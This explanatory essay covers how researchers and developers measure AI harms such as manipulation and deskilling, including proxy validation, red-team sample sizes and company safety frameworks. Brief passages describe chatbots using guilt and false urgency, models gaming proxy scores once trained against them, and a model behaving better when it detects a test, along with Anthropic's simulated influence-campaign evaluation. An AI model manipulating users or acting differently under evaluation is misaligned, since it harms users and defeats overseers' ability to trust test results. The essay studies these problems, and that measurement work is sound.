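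In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is another reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of safety. These conversations also became more common in the dataset between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and note that the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

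### What a transcript leaves out

The rates depend on how accurately a language model can find rare events. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation as mild would be within one level for everything except severe cases. If the model wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, this alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure for reality distortion. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the full analysis, which could make the reported rates too low.

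Even a perfect classifier could analyze only what people typed. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending a friendship. The transcript could be the same whether she sends the message and regrets it, rewrites it in her own words, or decides to phone her friend instead.

Sharma and colleagues looked for cases where the harm had apparently happened, such as when users acted on a false belief or said that a message they had sent "wasn't me". They found apparent reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and apparent action distortion in 0.018%, but no value judgement distortion, perhaps because people rarely say that they have adopted someone else's values.

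They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot. This is probably right, but a classifier can also overcount. For example, it might count someone who writes that they can't believe they listened to Claude when they are only complaining about a recipe.

The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it could not distinguish a user who asks a chatbot to write one difficult message, which may be sensible, from one who asks it to write every message over six months and may be losing confidence in their own judgement. A company would have to follow the same people over time to tell these cases apart. It would also need to ask them, or measure something outside the chat, to learn whether they were worse off.

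### Surveys, expert judgement and imagined scenarios

Most nurses and physicians in the survey that Lenharo reports worried about losing skills. The survey appeared in June 2026, ten months after the Polish study became public, so some respondents may have been reacting to what they had read rather than to changes in their own work. People can also worry about a tool before they have much experience of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey of lung specialists, asks about the risk of deskilling in a field where many uses of AI are still emerging.

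Employers can still use staff worries about losing skills to choose which tasks to test. If most nurses on a ward name the same task, it is a good candidate for a test without AI. But a low level of worry isn't reassuring, because people may not notice that they are getting worse. Asking staff when they last did the task without AI would be more useful, since they can answer without judging their own ability.

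Self-reports of thinking have a similar problem. Ehsan and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Confidence may lead people to check the AI's work less, or people who dislike checking may prefer to trust it. Some workers may also have been right to put less thought into easy tasks. A one-time survey can't separate these possibilities or show whether anyone has become less able to think critically.

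Experts can compare risks for which there is little data. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, where participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see other people's answers, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm within five years.

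The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers mention overreliance as an emerging risk, but the experts did not rate it among the five most severe. Manipulation is in the top-rated category, "dangerous capabilities", together with weapons development and several other threats. The experts gave this category as a whole a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is little evidence about the risk from manipulation alone.

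Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. The experts could agree after three rounds and still be wrong, especially if they have all read the same few studies. The severity scale may also suit sudden disasters better than gradual losses, because it is easier to count deaths from a cyberattack than to decide how many skilled accountants a society would have to lose before the harm became severe. A government can use the ratings to help decide what to study, but not to find out whether anybody has lost a skill.

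In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from a US government database and asked for up to five risks from using AI agents for each one. The model produced 8,356 hypothetical scenarios. The researchers placed 21.3% of all their scenarios in a category called capability erosion, which covers the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee AI. Only the category for agents' mistakes was larger, at 30.6%.

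The 21.3% is a share of imagined scenarios, so it doesn't measure how many workers will lose skills or how often real problems with AI agents will involve skill loss. The researchers told the model to consider how people interact with agents, and a different instruction would probably have produced a different share. Forty-five workers rated 450 scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. This suggests that the scenarios made sense to people who know the work, but plausible scenarios may still rarely happen.

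La Malfa and colleagues used imagined cases, which was reasonable because databases of AI incidents mostly contain sudden, visible failures, and workers are unlikely to report a gradual decline in their own skills. Capability erosion appeared mostly in scenarios where an agent assists a worker rather than doing the whole task. An employer could therefore test assisted tasks first, starting with those that staff must still be able to do when the agent fails.

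## How a proxy measure is validated

A convincing proxy can mislead, as doctors discovered with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die if they have certain irregular beats, and some drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Researchers chose patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress and randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

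The drugs tested in CAST reduced irregular heartbeats, the proxy, but more than doubled the death rate. Researchers who measured only heartbeats would have judged the drugs a success. Proxies for deskilling and manipulation are at the same stage as irregular heartbeats before CAST. They are plausible and sometimes correlated with the harm, but few researchers have checked whether improving the proxy reduces the harm.

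### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the condition a proxy must meet to replace the real outcome in a trial. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains that he wanted a test for an effect on the proxy to also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome.

Suppose researchers randomly give some pupils a tutoring app. They want to use an unassisted quiz after one week as a proxy for an exam at the end of the year. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria. For this trial, they mean that the app affects exam results, the app affects quiz scores, quiz scores are related to exam results, and the quiz accounts for the app's whole effect on the exam. The last criterion can be written as:

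P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Here *Z* is whether a pupil had the app, *S* is the quiz score and *Y* is the exam result. Once you know a pupil's quiz score, learning whether they had the app should not change your prediction of their exam result. If, among pupils who scored 70 on the quiz, those who had the app average 60 in the exam and those who didn't average 66, the quiz has missed some of the harm.

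Researchers can't check this without the exam results, which the proxy was meant to replace. A proxy can also meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another, so a quiz that is valid for a tutoring app may not be valid for an essay-writing assistant. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

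### The surrogate paradox

*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy and people with better proxy scores have better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

This can happen because part of the effect bypasses the proxy:

effect on outcome = (effect on proxy × value of each unit of proxy) + effect that bypasses the proxy

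Suppose an app gets pupils to attempt 10 more practice problems, each of which adds 0.2 marks to their exam score. That should add 2 marks. If the app's hints are so detailed that pupils also think less, and this lowers their score by 5 marks, the total effect is a loss of 3 marks. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish classrooms similarly raised practice scores while lowering exam scores.

A proxy can also mislead researchers when it shares a cause with the outcome. Motivated pupils may practise more and do better in exams, so practice would predict exam results even if it taught them nothing. An app that got everyone to practise more would then improve the proxy without improving exam results, and any side effect could make the results worse. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the model behind Prentice's criteria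 leaves out such common causes.

The paradox can arise even when more practice helps everyone. For example, an app might lead 80 confident pupils to do five more problems each and 20 struggling pupils to do five fewer. Suppose each problem adds 0.1 marks to a confident pupil's exam result and 1 mark to a struggling pupil's. Average practice rises by three problems, but the average exam result falls by 0.6 marks, because the confident pupils gain 40 marks in total and the struggling pupils lose 100. *Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that proxies can satisfy several formal definitions of a good surrogate and still produce the paradox.

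### Combining several proxies into a forecast

A single quiz probably can't capture everything that matters, so researchers may do better with several measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine short-term measures into a forecast of the long-term outcome. For the tutoring app, a researcher would start with records of past pupils that include their quiz scores, how often they skipped problems, and their final exam results. She would use these to build a model that predicts the exam, then apply it to pupils in a short trial of the app:

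surrogate index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

estimated long-term effect = average index with the app − average index without it

E[*Y* | *S*, *X*] is the average outcome (*Y*) among past pupils with the same short-term measures (*S*) and the same background (*X*), such as earlier grades.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. The first is that who gets the app is as good as random among pupils with the same background. The second is that the short-term measures capture the app's whole effect on the exam, as in Prentice's last criterion. The third, called comparability, is that the link between those measures and the exam is the same for past pupils as for pupils in the trial.

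Comparability is a particular problem for AI. Before chatbots, a good homework mark was evidence that a pupil could do the work. A model built on records from those years would predict equally good exam results for pupils who now get good marks by copying from a chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) stress that a measurement has to capture how the treatment works as well as predict outcomes accurately. They add that nobody can check whether it does from a trial that hasn't recorded the outcomes.

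*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate an effect on revenue over 18 months, then compared the estimates with the actual results. With more than a month of data, the two were indistinguishable. This shows that the method can work, but early revenue is probably a much better guide to later revenue than a quiz is to a surgeon's skill in ten years' time. The researchers also had to wait the full 18 months to confirm that the early estimates were accurate.

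*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes can make the surrogate index exaggerate long-term effects. An online company could even increase short-term engagement while driving users away in the long term.

### Four different claims about validity

People may call a test "validated" when they have checked quite different things. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, separates four claims. Schultzberg works at Spotify and wrote about ordinary product decisions, but the distinctions apply equally to measures of harm:

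| Claim | What researchers compare | Example for a tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people | Verdicts on individual replies | An LLM judge and teachers agree on which replies do the pupil's work |
| The benchmark ranks models as people do | Whole models | Teachers prefer the chatbots with the highest scores |
| The proxy tracks the outcome within one trial | People in that trial | Quiz scores account for the chatbot's effect on exam results |
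| Effects on the proxy predict effects on the outcome across trials | Many trials | Changes that raise quiz scores more also raise exam results more |

The agreement figures for ImpactBench and FIGS support only the claim about the judge. Prentice's criteria concern effects within a single trial. A developer deciding whether to release a new version has to predict the effect of this change from the effects of earlier ones, so it needs trial-level surrogacy, the claim about effects across trials.

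It might seem that a proxy which passes Prentice's test in every trial must also predict effects across trials. Schultzberg proves that it need not. In his counterexample, each trial follows two equations:

*S* = *δZ* + noise

*Y* = *bS* + noise

The intervention changes the proxy by *δ* and affects the outcome only through the proxy, so Prentice's last criterion holds. Its effect on the outcome is *b* × *δ*. Schultzberg lets *δ* be 1 or 2 and chooses *b* so that *b* × *δ* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever *δ* is.

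Suppose the proxy is hours of practice. One app adds two hours of useful practice and raises exam results by a point, while another adds two hours of drilling a bad method and lowers them by a point. Practice fully explains the result in both trials, but a new app that also adds two hours still has only a 50% chance of helping.

Conversely, a proxy can fail Prentice's last criterion in every trial and still predict the effect on the real outcome perfectly. Suppose one version of an app raises both quiz and exam scores by 3 points, another raises both by 5, and every other version also raises the two scores equally. The quiz then predicts the effect on the exam perfectly. But each pupil's quiz score also depends on luck, so it is an imperfect sign of what that pupil learned. Among pupils with the same quiz score, those who had the app would still do better in the exam on average, which the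 criterion does not allow.

### How noise weakens the apparent link

To establish trial-level surrogacy, researchers compare estimated effects from many past trials. They can summarise the strength of the link with R², the squared correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. An R² of 0 means no linear link and 1 means a perfect one. But trials only estimate effects, and errors in the estimates make the link look weaker:

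observed R² = reliability of proxy effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²

reliability = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented customer-support chatbot. The proxy is how often a judge thinks the chatbot's replies resolve the problem, and the outcome is how often problems are resolved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within a week. The true effects on the proxy have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, so the proxy's reliability is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. For the outcome, both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe an R² of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might abandon a fairly good proxy.

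The company can correct for this if it knows how large the errors are. But the correction assumes that errors in the proxy and the outcome are unrelated, which may be false if the company measures both in the same conversations. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true R² of 0.60 look like 0.86. A trial of a companion chatbot could easily have this problem, since someone having a bad week may both write more desperate messages and report feeling lonelier.

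### What a fairly good proxy leaves uncertain

Even a true R² of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for mistakes. If the effects follow a bell curve, Schultzberg's formulas for the effect on the outcome, given a measured gain *x* on the proxy, are:

expected effect = *μ*Y + (*c* ÷ *A*) × (*x* − *μ*S)

variance around it = *V*Y − *c*² ÷ *A*

In his example, past changes raised the proxy by an average of 0.5 percentage points (*μ*S) and the outcome by 0.05 (*μ*Y). The covariance between the two true effects, *c*, is about 0.465. The variance of measured proxy effects, *A*, is 4 + 1 = 5, and the variance of true outcome effects, *V*Y, is 0.09.

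For a measured gain of 2 points, the expected effect on the outcome is 0.05 + 0.093 × 1.5, or about 0.19 points. The variance is about 0.047, which gives a standard deviation of 0.216. Zero is 0.88 standard deviations below the expected effect, so there is about a 19% chance that the change does nothing or makes things worse. Without the proxy, that chance would be 43%. The proxy is informative, but a cautious company would still want a trial.

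If the company accepts a risk of at most 10%, it can release a change without a trial only when the measured gain is at least 2.94 points. Schultzberg calculates that the company could use the proxy alone to approve 14% of changes and reject 6%, and would need to test the remaining 80% or so on users.

These risks also depend on the assumption of a bell curve. Schultzberg simulated a mix of changes in which one in five had a weaker link between proxy and outcome. Of the changes the rule approved, 26% failed to help, although the rule was meant to keep that share below 10%.

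### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. He used 183 comparisons, each between two headlines. The proxy was a language model's rating of how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked.

The effects were measured fairly precisely, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the proxy and 0.74 for clicks. But after correcting for noise, the R² between effects on the proxy and effects on clicks was only 0.023. To keep the risk of a mistaken approval at 10%, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on the proxy's 100-point scale. Since no headline could gain that much, all 183 cases went to a trial under the rule.

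The result makes sense, because a headline that gives away an article's point may attract fewer clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch partly to show that a precise measure can still fail to predict the outcome. The example provides no direct evidence about skills or manipulation, but the mistake is easy to repeat. A developer might measure how politely a chatbot gives advice, get consistent scores, and learn almost nothing about whether people follow bad advice.

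Schultzberg also sorted the headline changes into ten types, but each type had only 9 to 27 comparisons, too few to establish or rule out a useful link within that type.

### Biased judges and mixed samples

If a judge's accuracy differs between two versions of a chatbot, testing more replies won't correct the error and will only make the wrong answer more precise. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one. The new version is 2 points better, but the judge scores it 0.25 points worse. Language models are known to favour their own writing, so this could happen whenever a developer changes the underlying model. Correcting the error requires people to label replies from both versions. This takes time, and for subtle manipulation, the labellers must be able to recognise it.

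Mixing different kinds of changes can make a useless proxy look good. Suppose small changes to a chatbot's instructions have little effect on either the proxy or the outcome, while replacing the model greatly improves both. A graph of outcome against proxy for all the changes will slope upwards, even if the proxy doesn't predict the outcome within either kind of change. Schultzberg gives a case in which R² is 0 within each of two groups but 0.81 when they are combined.

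This is why a benchmark that correctly ranks weak and strong models may not help a developer choose between two versions of the same model. Schultzberg recommends defining the kinds of change before looking at the data, though dividing the trials by kind of change leaves fewer in each group.

### Why skills and manipulation are harder

Companies such as Spotify can run hundreds of trials and see within days what users do. Far fewer trials measure both an early proxy and a later loss of skill. Most of the randomised skill experiments tested people on the same day, and Contractor and Reyes followed up after a week. With five pairs of effects, even a correlation of 0.85 between the effect on the proxy and the effect on later skill would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

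A hundred pairs might not be enough. In Schultzberg's simulations, a rule meant to keep mistaken approvals below 5% exceeded that limit in 20% of cases when it was based on 100 past trials, and in 6% when it was based on 400. A single developer is unlikely to have 100 long-term studies of deskilling.

Persuasion research is closer to having the necessary evidence. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found a link between factual claims and persuasiveness that held across 13 groups of persuaders, which is the kind of link trial-level surrogacy requires. But they measured persuasiveness as an immediate change of belief, and their later follow-up compared only two groups, AI and humans, which is too few to establish how well early effects predict lasting ones.

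Developers also replace models before long studies can finish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes using experiments with older models to predict a new model's effect on people from its benchmark scores. Researchers would run new experiments as spot checks or when the predicted effect looks dangerous. This would save money, but a forecast based on chatbots that only answer questions may be wrong for agents that do the whole task.

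Vaccaro and colleagues study how much AI helps people do harm. As in manipulation research, running the real experiment would be unethical, so they suggest testing a safe proxy task against other safe tasks that resemble it. For example, the proxy would have to predict performance on those tasks with an R² above 0.25 before researchers use it to draw conclusions about dangerous ones. This is a sensible first check, but the threshold is low. If the R² in Schultzberg's customer-support example were 0.25 instead of 0.6, a measured gain of 2 points would leave a 30% chance of no benefit. This comparison is rough because the two R² figures measure different things.

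Better simulated conversations would help with part of the problem. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study in which language models identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy from complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients, and to 64% when the models received the information through a conversation. When real people used the models and made the final decision, they identified the right condition only 34% of the time.

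More realistic test conversations could therefore account for 31 of the 61 percentage points lost. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to what people did with the answers, which no benchmark can measure. They got the 30 by subtraction, so it could include other differences, and they don't expect the same split elsewhere. For deskilling, the part that a benchmark can't measure may be larger, because the outcome depends on months of a person's behaviour.

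### When developers train against the proxy

A proxy that predicted harm in the past can stop predicting it once a developer trains a model to score well on the proxy, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Training rewards any change that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the outcome. For example, a chatbot might learn to ask for a student's ideas and then give the answer away. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, compare the problem to teaching to the test. As a developer relies more on the proxy, more of the recent gains in its score are likely to come from such changes, so a link found in older trials becomes a less reliable guide to harm.

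Schultzberg simulated a developer in this position. The proxy worked well for the first six rounds of product changes. From the seventh round, true gains of more than 2 points on the proxy began to worsen the outcome. The developer kept approving about 19 of every 150 changes on the proxy alone. Of those approved, 31% were now useless or harmful, although the rule was still supposed to keep that share to at most 10%.

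The developer would probably not have noticed, because it ran trials only on changes with middling scores. It released the high-scoring changes without a trial, so it never measured their effect on users. Schultzberg had the developer check for surprises in the trials it did run, but the check detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

The missing outcomes also distort later research. If a company's records include only changes that passed an earlier proxy test, the usual correction for noise can subtract more variation than the records contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true R² of 0.6 appear to be 1.

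### Audits, holdout groups and other remedies

The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which a developer takes a random sample of the changes already approved based on the proxy and tests them on users. Because the sample is random, the results represent all the approved changes. In Schultzberg's simulation, auditing 40% of approvals detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 rounds after it began.

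Schultzberg argues that audits are a small burden, since the company can release the change to most users while a small group keeps the old version. This is reasonable for customer support, where the outcome is known within a week, but measuring deskilling would require months of use followed by unassisted tests. Detection in his simulation also took roughly 27 audits (19 approvals × 40% × 3.5 rounds). A developer that approved ten major versions a year and audited four would need nearly seven years to complete 27 audits.

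Developers can also keep a long-term holdout group, a random set of users who don't get a new feature for months or years. If a company added a writing assistant to its email program, it could withhold the assistant from 1% of customers, then compare how well both groups write without it. Unlike a single audit, a holdout can detect harm that builds up over several updates.

People in the holdout group miss a useful feature or keep an older version with known faults. They may use another company's assistant instead, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the harm. A large company could easily hold out enough users to detect a small effect, but it would have to persuade them to take a writing test, and those who agreed might be unusually confident writers.

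Researchers could test proxies on older technologies whose long-term effects they can already measure, instead of waiting for the long-term effects of AI. For satellite navigation, they could check whether people who stopped planning their own routes in the first months of using it were worse at finding their way ten years later. This would be relatively cheap if records of the early behaviour existed, but often they don't. Applying the results to AI also requires assuming that people lose skills such as medical reasoning in similar ways to map-reading.

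The aftermath of CAST shows how hard it is to judge where a result applies. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors too readily extended the trial's findings from patients with recent heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. Likewise, a proxy's success or failure with autopilots might not carry over to chatbots.

A cheaper compromise is to measure the real outcome in a few people and use it to correct the proxy for everyone else. Dean and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

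corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (actual − predicted) among the people tested

Suppose a model uses chat records to predict that 10,000 programmers would average 70 on an unassisted test. The employer tests 300 of them at random. They average 66, but the model predicted 71 for them. The corrected estimate for the whole group is therefore 70 + (66 − 71) = 65. This removes the model's average error without testing everyone. But if 300 people are too few to detect a small loss of skill, adding inaccurate predictions won't help much. The employer also still has to wait until the outcome can be measured.

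### What an unvalidated proxy can still show

A developer that can't do this validation may still learn something useful from a proxy if the developer makes a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that researchers need more evidence the further their claim goes beyond what they measured. The Anthropic coding trial is good evidence that programmers who used AI knew less about a new library shortly afterwards, but it would take much more evidence to show that AI makes people worse programmers.

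*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this defence more precise for red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur accepts many criticisms of these tests but denies that they are nearly worthless. She calculates which claims a result can support.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot invents false deadlines in 1% of conversations or only 0.5%. It runs *n* tests and finds no false deadlines. The number of tests needed for this clean result to be convincing is roughly:

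*n* = −ln *τ* ÷ [*p* × (1 − *r*)]

Here *p* is the higher rate, *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher one, and *τ* sets how far the result should shift the odds. For a tenfold shift towards the lower rate, *τ* is 0.1, and Kaur calculates that the developer needs 458 tests. AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for a question like this.

Rare behaviour needs far more tests. Sharma and colleagues rated about one Claude conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A developer would need about 6,000 conversations with no such cases to get equally strong evidence that a new model had halved that rate. If the original rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests with no cases would not double the odds that the new model had halved it. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such rare harms.

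Kaur also calculates that, at a harm rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test that finds one harmful reply. This is a less striking defence of clean results than it sounds, because a chatbot with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful replies to 520 prompts, so finding only one is also evidence for the lower rate.

Her point that a high success rate doesn't make a good test is more useful for manipulation research. If a simulated user can provoke 90% of safe chatbots and 90% of unsafe ones into using guilt, researchers can't tell from a chatbot's result which kind it is. If a test provokes 90% of unsafe chatbots and 10% of safe ones, one clean result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a behaviour with a rate of one in 1,000. Researchers therefore need to try their tests on chatbots they already have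 good reason to consider safe, as well as on those they suspect.

Kaur's calculation covers only whether a test is large enough. She adds that the test prompts must resemble real use and that a model's good behaviour must extend beyond those exact prompts. A model that detects a test and behaves better during it would violate the second condition. Even if a test meets both conditions, it supports only a claim about how the model behaves. Kaur accepts the lesson from medicine that a proxy supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned.

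The defence works best for process harm, since a developer can reasonably report that its chatbot seldom invents deadlines without knowing how many customers would have believed them. It is weaker for a learning score, because the decision to release a tutoring chatbot depends on what pupils will learn, even if the published claim is only about the chatbot's replies.

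## How developers and regulators use the measures

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before validated measures of these harms exist. Several publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some of these frameworks cover manipulation, so measures of it can affect whether a model is released.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

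Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

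Before it first releases a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model is to each of its thresholds. A model that reaches an earlier alert threshold gets a closer assessment. If the model has reached the main threshold, staff must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must then approve the release. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk.

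Google DeepMind (2026) presents its experiments with human participants as part of this work. Akbulut and colleagues say that some of their results had already appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and safety report, but the figures on how often the model used manipulative cues were new. Outsiders therefore learned about the model's effect on people's beliefs before they learned how often it used these cues.

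The threshold doesn't specify how far beliefs must move, or in how many people. In the finance experiments, the chatbot told to use manipulative cues strengthened beliefs about three times as often as the information cards did. The framework doesn't make clear whether that is close to "substantially". Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance group GovAI, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement and not explaining who can block a release.

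The manipulation threshold covers only misuse, meaning harm caused by someone who deliberately exploits the model. It would cover a propagandist using Gemini to mislead voters, but probably not a companion chatbot that made lonely people dependent on it without anyone intending this.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower kind of threshold, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for weapons such as biological agents and another for models that might evade human oversight, but none for manipulation. This gap is important because researchers are much more likely to find moderate effects than severe ones in experiments that are ethical to run.

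Google argues that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so very costly security against model theft isn't justified. This argument is reasonable for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose. It is less convincing for private conversations, since few of the people the chatbot steered in the book experiment noticed any bias.

### Why OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework

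In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to prepare for severe risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

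OpenAI now tracks a capability under the framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's fuller explanation that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz found the argument entirely unpersuasive.

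OpenAI's case is weak if it rests on persuasion being hard to measure, because researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. The case is stronger if it rests on the speed and permanence of the harm. In the two political persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the AI's effect remained after one month in the first study, and about 15% remained after five to ten months in the second. But a vote cast or money sent to a fraudster in the meantime can't be undone.

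OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

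Monitoring suits organised campaigns because they may leave traces across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. However, a company can count only the operations it finds, and its records don't show whether anybody believed the propaganda. Monitoring also begins after people have been exposed.

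### What Anthropic tests and reports

Anthropic also has separate voluntary and legal frameworks. According to its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Manipulation comes under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, the risks it listed did not include manipulation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have listed manipulation more because of regulation than because of better measurement.

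One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and other obstacles. In one scenario, the model has to discourage people from voting by making a coordinated campaign look like a grassroots movement. Anthropic uses a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that the result reflects the model's ability rather than how often it refuses.

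In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model scored within the range associated with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. It added that the test was a simulation and appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. Because the test was a simulation, the score is evidence that the model can organise a campaign, but not that the campaign would keep real voters at home.

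When a model's score on a persuasion test crosses a threshold, a developer that acts on the score may restrict a model that would persuade hardly anyone, but if it sets the score aside because the test is unrealistic, the threshold has little practical effect. The developer would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result if it decided in advance what further evidence, such as an experiment with human participants, would settle whether the model is persuasive.

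Other measures have led to changes in a product. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the models' standing instructions on claude.ai, and said it was working on the problem in training for later models. A change to claude.ai doesn't necessarily protect people who use the same model through another company's app. Conversely, the Center for Humane Technology notes that evaluators often test a model directly and so miss the instructions and design features that a product adds.

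In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, and gave fewer failed or borderline responses in a new multi-turn test of election integrity. Anthropic's alignment assessment also covers sycophancy, as the earlier system card for Opus 4.5 shows. These tests score the model's behaviour, so they have the same limits as the benchmarks. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring users' autonomy, but Anthropic lists no threshold for user autonomy.

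### Significant harm in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. It bans these two only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues describe this as a definition based mainly on outcomes. The rule also requires a particular kind of method, so it would not cover excellent advice that led to harm. But a chatbot that uses guilt and false urgency doesn't break the rule if significant harm is unlikely, even though the attempt is already a process harm.

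The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the code must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They therefore need a way to decide when the risk of manipulation is too high. OpenAI reviews its risk tiers when it makes such decisions, but it has no tiers for manipulation.

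For ethical reasons, experiments can't directly test for significant harm, so Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller outcomes. They also wanted to detect lesser harms, which may add up to a large one for society.

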